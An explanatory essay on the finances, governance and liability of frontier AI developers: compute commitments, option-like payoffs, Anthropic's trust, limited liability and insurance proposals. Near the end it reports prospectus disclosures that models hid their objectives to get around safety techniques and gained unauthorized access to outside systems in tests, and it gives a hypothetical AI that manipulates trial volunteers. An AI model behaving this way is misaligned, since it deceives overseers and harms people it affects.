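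Anthropic must keep some of these promises even if it has no use for the capacity. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, a total of $276.2 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contracts run until 2033 with Google and Microsoft and until 2036 with Amazon. Zinner found that Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, although Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

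Other published totals are larger because they count more. The descriptions of the third and fourth figures below are inferences from the sums.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $417 billion | Future leases of computing power and infrastructure |
| Up to $567 billion | Probably those leases plus an order for Google's chips |
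| About $800 billion | Probably those leases plus purchase contracts with four suppliers |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

The $417 billion figure for the leases comes from Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026). Anthropic separately estimated that it would pay $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. The leases and the upper estimate add up to $567 billion, the total in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

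Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion fits a different sum, which adds two other items to the leases. In the first version of the prospectus, the minimum payments to the three cloud companies came to $269.4 billion, and a contract with SpaceX's AI business was worth up to $120.5 billion. With the leases, the total is up to $807 billion.

Anthropic left the totals blank in that first version. An early November amendment put its compute commitments at $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November put them at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

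Only part of the $900.9 billion resembles debt. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. At the expected rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic could leave after paying roughly $20 billion from December onward. The $276.2 billion is a better measure of what Anthropic must pay regardless of demand, although it is probably committed to many of the leases too.

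Even a binding contract differs from a loan, because Anthropic receives computing power in return. That capacity may be worth more than it costs if demand for AI stays strong. If demand collapses, it will be worth much less, just when Anthropic is least able to pay for it.

A large contract may therefore be a case of risk-shifting. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of other assets agrees to pay $100 billion for capacity that is equally likely to be worth $140 billion or $30 billion. The contract loses $15 billion on average. But the shareholders gain $40 billion in the good case and lose only the $20 billion in the bad case, for an average gain of $10 billion. The supplier loses $25 billion on average if it can't find another customer. If the developer had $200 billion of other assets, its shareholders would bear the whole loss in the bad case. They would lose $15 billion on average and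 should refuse the contract.

Anthropic currently looks more like the second developer. It had $131 billion before the offering, and the share sales added $117.6 billion before costs. That money would pay more than three years of bills at the coming year's rate even with no revenue, though it would also have to cover salaries and all other expenses. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

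Judging by the share price, Anthropic's assets could also lose most of their value before its suppliers lost anything. If the computing power is worth what it costs, those assets are worth Anthropic's $1.5 trillion of equity plus whatever it has promised to pay. They could fall by 84% if it owes only the minimum payments of $276.2 billion, or by 62% if it owes the full $900.9 billion. A fair gamble moves money from suppliers to shareholders only if its bad outcome is a larger fall than that. This margin would shrink quickly if the share price fell, because the minimum payments would stay the same.

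Fixed bills also make Anthropic riskier in a way that doesn't depend on default. Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), but the company still has to pay for its computing capacity. Suppose a developer earns $100 of revenue, pays $55 for computing it has already ordered and spends $35 on everything else. If revenue falls by 10% and it cannot cut its costs, its $10 profit disappears. Fixed costs raise the company's financial risk but give shareholders no reason to want that risk, because they bear both the gains and the losses.

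Dario Amodei has said that a developer with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much can't pay its bills. At a conference in December 2025, he said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. A company trying to exploit its suppliers would plan for the best outcomes. But Anthropic's policy is only as cautious as its forecasts, and even by those forecasts there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be lower than planned.

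### How suppliers protect themselves

Suppliers see the danger and, like Jensen and Meckling's lenders, ask for terms that allow for it. In March 2026, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% during a breach. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so a note outstanding for five years would grow by 56%. The shareholders' strike price therefore rises over time, much as a hurdle does in a private fund.

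Google and Amazon have also attached conditions to future funding. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, but it can delay the part that depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. These conditions limit what the two companies could lose, but they could also make a crisis worse for Anthropic, because Google may delay its money when Anthropic's revenue falls short.

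Several suppliers also own shares, which weakens the conflict. If a gamble moves $100 from Google as a supplier to Anthropic's shareholders, Google would recover about $15 with a stake at its 14.99% limit. It would still lose about $85, so owning shares does not make a supplier indifferent to risk-shifting.

OpenAI's position looks similar, although less is known about its contracts. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, about thirteen times its annualized revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion are also about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Until then, it depends on private investors for new money, so a failed funding round could bring it closer to the point where its shareholders' claim behaves like an option.

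### Developers inside larger companies

The AI developer xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which raised $86.2 billion in a public offering in June 2026. SpaceX's outside shareholders own a single stock that covers rockets, satellites and AI. If the AI business failed, the other businesses would still have value, so these shareholders have a smaller part of their investment at stake in AI than Anthropic's shareholders do.

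Musk has a more option-like claim than Anthropic's founders do. Before the offering, SpaceX granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards that depend on the company reaching market-value milestones. Gerut reports that one award also requires a human colony on Mars and the other data centres in space. If he meets every goal, the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion.

Such an award pays nothing just below a milestone and a very large amount just above it. A fair gamble that might take the company past the milestone can therefore raise the award's expected value, as with carry below the hurdle. Musk's existing SpaceX shares would fall in value if the gamble failed, which gives him a reason for caution that a typical GP, with a 1% stake, mostly lacks. The second award also rewards a particular kind of AI investment, since conventional data centres would not meet its terms.

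Alphabet and Meta fund AI development largely from their advertising businesses and have not sold separate shares in their AI units. Staff at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI developer, receive shares in Alphabet. If an AI unit makes up a tenth of its parent's value, the parent's shares gain only 10% if the unit doubles in value and lose 10% if it fails completely. The parent can also cover the unit's bills after a failed project. These developers have no separate strike price close to the value of the AI business, so the comparison with carry is weaker than for a young company that depends on its investors.

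## Who decides how much risk an AI developer takes

A GP owns an option on the fund's profits and also chooses the fund's investments. In a company, the right to a share of the money (cash-flow rights) and the right to decide what the company does (control rights) can belong to different people. A payoff like carry affects a developer's choices only if someone who holds it has control or can influence the people who do.

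### Why venture funds want bold strategies

Venture funds that own shares in AI developers pay their managers carry, and these funds depend on a few very large winners. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites figures from one large limited partner that had invested in many venture funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times its cost, and the best in a top fund returned about 70 times. The top funds also had more investments that lost money.

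Suppose a $100 million fund with no hurdle puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Under a cautious strategy, each company returns $6.5 million for certain. Under a bold strategy, each company has an independent one-in-twenty chance of a huge success and otherwise returns nothing. The table gives average receipts in millions of dollars.

| Strategy in each company | Fund's value | GP's carry | LPs receive |
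|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 130 | 6 | 124 |
| Bold, success returns 26 times the cost | 130 | 13.2 | 116.8 |
| Bold, success returns 60 times the cost | 300 | 47.2 | 252.8 |

With a payoff of 26 times, a bold strategy only moves money from the LPs to the GP, as the option argument predicts, but with a payoff of 60 times the LPs gain as well. A venture fund might therefore prefer bold strategies even without carry, and carry strengthens that preference. Broughman and Wansley cite a finding that the 25% of venture funds with the most company-specific risk beat their benchmark by 2.55% per quarter, while the 25% with the least fell short by 1.6% per quarter. Some of that gap may be mechanical, because a fund that happens to own a huge winner will also have volatile returns.

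### How investors persuade founders

In the same gamble, the fund has a 64% chance of at least one success, but each company's founder has a 95% chance of getting nothing. A founder with $1 million in savings, logarithmic utility and a stake equal to the fund's would end up with $7.5 million under the cautious strategy. The boldest strategy has twice the average payoff, but to this founder it would be worth only as much as a guaranteed $1.3 million.

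Broughman and Wansley think that venture capital investors want more risk and founders resist it. In their view, the usual theory, in which investors watch over founders to stop them from misusing the money, gets risk backwards. They describe an implicit bargain in which founders pursue high-risk strategies and, in return, investors let them sell some shares early, keep their jobs when the company struggles and have a soft landing if it fails. The liquidation preference also encourages founders to take risk, since it turns their common stock into something like an option.

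Investors have become more lenient with founders. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founding chief executives had lost the job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. The investors who backed FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, did not take board seats.

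Competition between investors could also explain this leniency. Broughman and Wansley reply that investors could compete by paying more for their shares instead. But a higher price leaves the founder with a larger stake in the same risky company, so a cautious founder may prefer job security and some early cash. Broughman and Wansley base their argument on a hypothetical contract and a set of cases, and the trends they describe would look much the same if investors were lenient only because they feared missing the next big company.

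### Why this channel is weak at the largest developers

A fund that owns 1% of a developer gains $1 billion if the developer's value rises by $100 billion, and its GP earns $200 million of that as carry. But a stake that small gives the GP little power over the company.

In Anthropic's last private round, investors paid $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Four firms led the round: Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia. Even if they had supplied all the money, each would have bought an average of only 1.7% of the company. They also had little prospect of the very large returns that venture funds depend on, because Anthropic would have to be worth nearly $10 trillion for them to make ten times their money.

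The GPs of funds that invested early have a different reason for caution. Their carry is far in the money, so it no longer gives them much reason to gamble. If one developer makes up most of a fund's value, the GP is also no longer diversified, so its position resembles the founder's.

Venture investors had only a small voice on Anthropic's board. Before the offering, holders of preferred stock elected one of seven directors, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Holders of common stock elected two, and a trust chose the other four. If the preferred holders' director objected to certain share issues, such as new employee option plans, provisions that protected investors from dilution took effect. These provisions helped protect investors' money but did not let them choose the company's strategy.

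### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic separates votes from money more thoroughly than most companies do. It has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
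| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class F is a single share, and new stock can't dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's, and that it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a takeover.

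The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the equity. Together they own a little under a tenth of Anthropic, and if they honour their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, they will keep about 2% and still cast 50.1% of general votes. A decision that costs the company $10 billion would cost them about $900 million today and less than $200 million after the donations. They could then more easily afford either an expensive safety measure or an ambitious project that loses money, so their beliefs about AI would matter more than their payoff.

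Class T is also a single share. It lets the trust fill four of the seven board seats. The other three are filled by general votes, in which the founders have a majority. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who choose their own successors. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

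The trust's power has limits. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The law scholar Kevin Frazier notes that the founders helped to select the first trustees, which could either protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

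Nobody at Anthropic therefore has both the GP's payoff and the GP's freedom to choose. The founders have great influence, but they mostly own plain shares. The trustees choose most of the directors but own no shares. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and holds the milestone awards described earlier, comes closer to the GP's position.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the operating company, and it also holds an option, the warrant described earlier. But any gain from the warrant would fund charitable work, so the foundation's directors have no personal reason to seek a wider spread of outcomes.

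The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to these powers in a memorandum with California's attorney general. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee intervenes.

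Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made partial exceptions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a nonvoting observer on the commercial board.

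### What a public benefit corporation must balance

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

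*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth can sue to enforce this balance. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. People who own no shares can't sue under this duty, even if the company's conduct affects them. Courts also defer to directors who make a decision carefully and without a conflict of interest.

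The duty therefore allows directors to be cautious but doesn't require it. Directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous product have a good defence against shareholders, and those who approve it also have little to fear, because the people with the strongest reason to object can't bring the case. Directors of ordinary companies have much of the same freedom, since they can usually defend spending on safety as good for long-term profits.

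Anthropic's trust has a similar gap. According to the company's legal advisers, Anthropic itself and some groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might sue if the trustees harmed the company's value, but would have little reason to sue them for tolerating a danger that made the company money.

### The argument that control drifts towards profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies give up social aims under market pressure. Suppose shares in a clean company trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A small shareholder knows that refusing would hardly affect the outcome, so they accept even if they would rather the company stayed clean. Directors who fear such a bid may decide to pollute before one is made.

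This mechanism became more relevant to Anthropic when it sold shares to the public. But a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of general votes and could not replace the trust's directors.

The Harvard chapter argues that AI developers have guarded against the wrong group. They limited shareholders' power but gave large stakes to employees and suppliers of computing power, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". A developer can't easily replace either, so both groups have power even without votes. Google, for example, holds non-voting stock in Anthropic but also supplies much of its computing capacity.

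The chapter's main evidence is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit's board had full legal control and no duty to make a profit. After it fired Altman, many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Investors were reportedly pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares. That sale eventually valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

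Employees may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had acted badly. The chapter presents its account of their motives as speculative, and an independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The episode is good evidence that legal control can fail when staff and suppliers refuse to cooperate, but weaker evidence that they refused because of their shares.

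The chapter also assumes that employees with equity want more risk, but only those with options near the strike price have a reason to want risk that doesn't raise the company's expected value. Ordinary shares do give employees a reason to favour profit when the harm falls on outsiders, as in the earlier example of the skipped safety test. The drift argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect harm to outsiders than to expect financial risk-taking.

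The chapter suggests paying staff in shares that depend on meeting safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and the harm might appear long after the usual three-year award had paid out. Another proposal is a cheap loan that turns into shares, diluting the other owners, if the company abandons its mission. Few investors are likely to want such a loan.

### Control without a share of the profits

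The reply to the drift argument is that separating control from cash-flow rights removes the option motive from the people with the final say. Unlike a GP or an ordinary director who owns shares, a trustee has the same wealth whether Anthropic doubles in value or fails, and so gains nothing financially from a wider range of outcomes.

Trustees without a financial stake also lose no money if a gamble fails, so their restraint has to come from judgment, reputation and commitment to the mission. Gad Weiss, writing for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, argues that disinterested controllers have less reason to ignore a danger, but they know less about the product than the founders do and may fail to notice it. He adds that people who supply money, talent or computing power keep their informal influence no matter who holds the votes.

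The separation is also incomplete. Anthropic's trust chooses directors, but executives with large shareholdings run the company day to day and decide much of what the board hears. OpenAI's foundation can stop a release only if its committee learns enough about it in time.

### The need to raise more money

A developer that depends on new funding has a reason to take risks even if its managers own no stake in it. Suppose a developer will run out of cash in a year, and investors will supply more only if its revenue reaches $20 billion. A careful release schedule would bring in $18 billion for certain. A rushed schedule has equal chances of bringing in $10 billion or $25 billion. Its average is lower, at $17.5 billion, but it is the only plan that could secure the funding the company needs to survive.

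First-time GPs face the same kind of threshold when they try to raise a second fund, but failing to reach it hurts them less. A GP that can't raise another fund still manages the old one and collects fees on it for years, and the companies it has bought keep operating. A developer that can't raise money may not be able to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. Developers also return to investors more often. OpenAI, for example, had two funding rounds in 2026.

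This dependence gives investors and suppliers influence beyond their votes. Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Google's and Amazon's conditions for future funding of Anthropic reward growth, and a developer can sometimes grow faster by testing less. Broughman and Wansley's bargain depends on the same influence, because founders who can't be outvoted have little reason to follow an investor's preferred strategy unless they will need more money.

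Investors have less power to pressure a developer that has more cash. Anthropic has enough after its offering that its founders could probably refuse an investor's demands for some time. OpenAI still relies on private funding rounds, so Altman has to persuade investors to keep paying for the company's growth, even though he received no shares in its conversion.

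## Harm that exceeds what a developer can pay

However a developer divides its profits and votes, its owners together can lose no more than the company is worth. The people it harms could lose much more. If V is the company's value and D is the damages it owes, the owners keep

max(V − D, 0)

Shareholders of an indebted company have the same payoff, with lenders in place of the injured. Another way to write it is

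V − D + max(D − V, 0)

The last term is the payoff of a put option, which is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. The owners pay nothing for this option, and when D is larger than V, they can hand the company over to the people it has injured and leave the rest of the bill unpaid.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, since they lose everything either way.

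In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, L is the harm it would do and y is the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for the harm however careful it was. An injurer who is indifferent to risk and has less than L therefore minimizes

x + p(x) × y

This leads to too little care. It also leads to too much dangerous activity, because the injurer will go ahead with anything that brings in more than x + p(x) × y, even if society as a whole loses.

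The table shows what companies of different sizes would spend on safety for a product with a 1% chance of causing $15 trillion of harm, assuming that each $3 billion spent halves that chance.

| Company's value | Spending on safety | Remaining chance of accident |
|---|---|---|
| Below $430 billion | Nothing | 1% |
| $1.5 trillion | $5.4 billion | 0.29% |
| $5 trillion | $10.6 billion | 0.087% |
| $15 trillion | $15.3 billion | 0.029% |

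Only the last company spends as much as would be best for society. The $1.5 trillion company stops at $5.4 billion because another dollar would save its owners less than a dollar, which leaves the chance of an accident ten times too high.

Under the other main rule, negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that this rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability. If courts required $15.3 billion of safety spending in this example, any company worth more than about $5.5 trillion would comply. The $1.5 trillion company still would not, because it would save $5.6 billion by spending only $5.4 billion on safety and accepting an average liability of $4.3 billion.

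### A release with a 1% chance of disaster

The same gap affects whether a developer releases a model. For example, a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its offering, might consider a release with a 1% chance of causing $15 trillion of harm. If the release adds g to the company's value, the owners have a 99% chance of keeping $1.5 trillion plus g and a 1% chance of losing their whole stake. They gain on average if g is more than about $15 billion, but society gains on average only if g is more than the expected harm of $150 billion.

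For example, if the release adds $50 billion, the owners gain $34.5 billion on average and everyone else loses $134.5 billion. The difference between the two thresholds, $135 billion, is the value of the put option the owners hold for free.

Harm of this size is extreme but has precedents. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage. Anthropic could have paid for damage on Katrina's scale from the cash it held after its offering, so the judgment-proof problem would arise only in a much larger disaster.

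The example makes several assumptions. Courts collect everything the company owns, the company has no insurance, and its owners are indifferent to risk. Changing other assumptions moves the thresholds:

- The company's assets keep their value after the accident and go to the victims. In reality, much of a developer's market value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could destroy. The owners' threshold would stay the same, but society's would rise to about $167 billion.
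- The victims always win in court. If they won only half the time, and the company otherwise kept its full value, the owners would need a gain of only about $7.5 billion.
- Customers pay exactly what the release is worth to them. If it adds $100 billion to the company's value and gives customers another $100 billion of benefit, society gains $50 billion on average. Owners who had to bear the full $150 billion of average harm would nevertheless refuse.

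Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, considers the argument that developers shouldn't have to pay in full for harm because they don't capture all the benefit they create and so can't afford heavy liability. The alternative is to impose full liability and pay a separate subsidy for the public benefit, so that everyone can see the size of both.

Owners with limited liability still have a financial reason to avoid danger that brings no extra profit. A GP whose fund is below its hurdle may prefer a gamble that adds nothing to the fund's average value, but the owners of the $1.5 trillion company would turn down a dangerous release that added nothing, because they would lose $15 billion on average. Between two equally profitable releases, they would choose the safer one. But they have no financial reason to care how far the harm exceeds the company's value. They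 would require a gain of about $15 billion to accept the dangerous release, whether the accident would do $15 trillion of damage or $150 trillion.

A company worth $100 billion would accept the same release for a gain of about $1 billion, while one worth $5 trillion would need about $50 billion because it has more to lose. Selling shares to outsiders can therefore narrow the gap between the possible harm and what the company can pay, as long as the company keeps the money or invests it well. Anthropic's stock sales in November brought in $117.6 billion before costs, which raises the gain required in the example by about $1.2 billion. But a company can undo this effect by paying cash out to its shareholders or by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets.

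### What the law makes developers pay for

The assumption that courts would collect everything is generous. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that negligence was the only route to liability clearly available against AI developers in the United States. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

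A developer that ran the usual tests before releasing a model would therefore probably not be liable if someone got around its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Shavell's favourable result for negligence depends on courts requiring the right amount of care. If they require only what other developers already do, a company can meet the standard cheaply and owe nothing for the remaining danger. If an accident happened, its owners would then lose only from the damage to its business.

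Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. As of January 2026, developers were not automatically liable for all the harm their systems cause, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Some of the earliest tests of their liability are lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. These cases concern harm to individuals, which a large developer could easily afford to compensate. If the families win, they would establish that developers can owe damages for what their models do, but this would not solve the problem of harm too large for developers to pay for.

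### The public has no contract

LPs and lenders who expect a GP or a company's owner to gamble can demand better terms or withhold their money, so the GP or owner has a reason to promise restraint.

Outsiders whom an AI system might injure have no capital to withhold from its developer. The developer can therefore become more dangerous to them without paying more to raise money. Its shares may even be worth more, because investors receive the profit from the dangerous release while outsiders bear most of the expected harm. The most important difference between carry and limited liability is that the market that disciplines a reckless GP can reward a reckless developer.

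People who have contracts with a developer can get better protection. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a fixed limit. The prospectus also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance did not fully cover. That settlement was about a thousandth of Anthropic's value at the offering. Strangers can evidently make a developer pay when the law recognizes their claim and the developer can afford the sum.

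For larger harms, the public depends on governments to set terms on its behalf. A public benefit corporation's legal duty to consider the people it affects is a poor substitute, because those people can't sue to enforce it.

### Extinction

Shareholders in a bankrupt company keep their homes and other savings. Human extinction would kill shareholders and founders along with everyone else, so they would lose more than the value of their shares. But no share, option or insurance policy would pay out, and, as Weil points out, nobody would be left to sue.

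Fear of dying gives owners a reason for caution that a GP does not have, but their own deaths would be a tiny part of the total harm. Anthropic's seven founders make up about one billionth of the world's 8.3 billion people. Even ten million shareholders would make up only one in 830.

The effect on their choices depends on how likely extinction is. Consider a shareholder with $10,000 of stock who values their own life at $10 million, a little below the figures US agencies use to weigh the cost of safety rules. A 1% chance of extinction would cost this person $100,000, so they would accept it only if their stock gained more than ten times its current value. But a one-in-a-million chance would cost them $10, so they would accept it if their stock rose by slightly more than 0.1%. For a $1.5 trillion company, that is a gain of about $1.5 billion. At the same value per life, the risk would cost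 everyone now alive a total of $83 billion, without counting future generations.

Self-interest therefore discourages large risks of extinction but does far too little to discourage small ones. A founder has much more money at stake than this shareholder, but another billion dollars adds little to the life of someone who already has $20 billion. A selfish founder should be unwilling to accept a substantial chance of death for more wealth.

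Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate covers all AI, not just Anthropic's models. Someone who holds it and still builds advanced AI can't be relying on limited liability for protection. Their reasons could include hope for very large benefits or a belief that competitors would build the same systems anyway.

Share prices provide little information about the risk of extinction. Investors who expect an ordinary bankruptcy can profit by betting against the shares, but they could never collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

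### Anthropic's warnings and the limits of insurance

Anthropic says in its prospectus that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". According to Nolan, the company also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they are safe. The company also says capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The prospectus also discloses, Mills reports, that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests.

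In its prospectus, Anthropic also says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests suggest a problem, and warns that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Readers disagree about how frank these warnings are. Mills calls them the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings and finds them more than four times as long as Meta's. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. Because companies list risks partly to stop shareholders from later claiming they weren't warned, the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Investors could read the list and decide whether to accept the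 risk, a choice the rest of the public didn't have.

Insurance could make up for a developer's lack of assets, but the prospectus warns that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. AI Frontiers gives two reasons. Insurers set prices using a long record of past losses, which doesn't exist for a new and fast-changing technology. A single disaster could also exceed any one insurer's capital and strain the companies that insure insurers.

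Developers also have little reason to buy such cover. In the release example, a fair price for full insurance would be $150 billion, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the owners would never have to bear. Shavell showed that owners who are indifferent to risk would buy no insurance in this position, and that even cautious owners would buy none if their assets were small enough compared with the harm.

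A government could make insurance compulsory. This works well if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and set the premium accordingly, but it can make matters worse if the insurer can't. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $200 million of assets must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The utility may then skip extra inspections, because the insurer would pay for an accident. Without the policy, the risk of losing its own $200 million would give it some reason to inspect.

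### Making developers pay for risk before a catastrophe

A simpler rule would ban any company that can't pay for the worst harm it might do. Shavell noted in 1986, and again in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), that such a rule also excludes companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average. The company in the release example could afford the average harm of $150 billion, but the rule would require it to have $15 trillion. Several newer proposals would instead charge developers for creating a risk, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

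Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. A court would order payment for those injuries and add a sum for the much larger disaster a similar failure could have caused.

If there were 100 near misses for every $15 trillion catastrophe, the company would have to pay about $150 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, which it could afford. If there were only five, it would have to pay $3 trillion for each, twice what the company is worth. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. They might well be, since a system that hid its aims until it could do great damage would give no earlier warning.

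In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that courts' estimates of such risks would vary widely, so developers might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety research. Trout proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophic claims and charge them a fee before each large training run. In the release example, a fee of $135 billion would cover the average harm beyond the company's assets, so the owners would go ahead only if society also gained.

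The fee would have to depend on how dangerous each model is. The US government's scheme for nuclear plants set fees by a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. Trout would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers, and scoring them with a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Developers would want the estimates to be low, so most respondents would be independent, and the government could leave out a developer's own answers when it set that developer's fee.

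Experts may not know what to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list all the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, let alone give each a probability. If the experts put the risk in the example at 0.1% instead of 1%, the fee would fall to $13.5 billion and many harmful releases would go ahead. The paper suggests having one team write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance specialists estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would add catastrophes to the list, but the list would still be incomplete.

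Unlike any form of damages, a fee paid in advance can discourage developers from risking extinction. Trout notes that governments could not pay damages for extinction either, but the developer would already have paid the fee. With the values used earlier, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $83 billion. For a 1% chance, it would be $830 trillion, which amounts to a ban.

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead of the government. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. AI Frontiers proposes charging safer developers less, based on independent audits.

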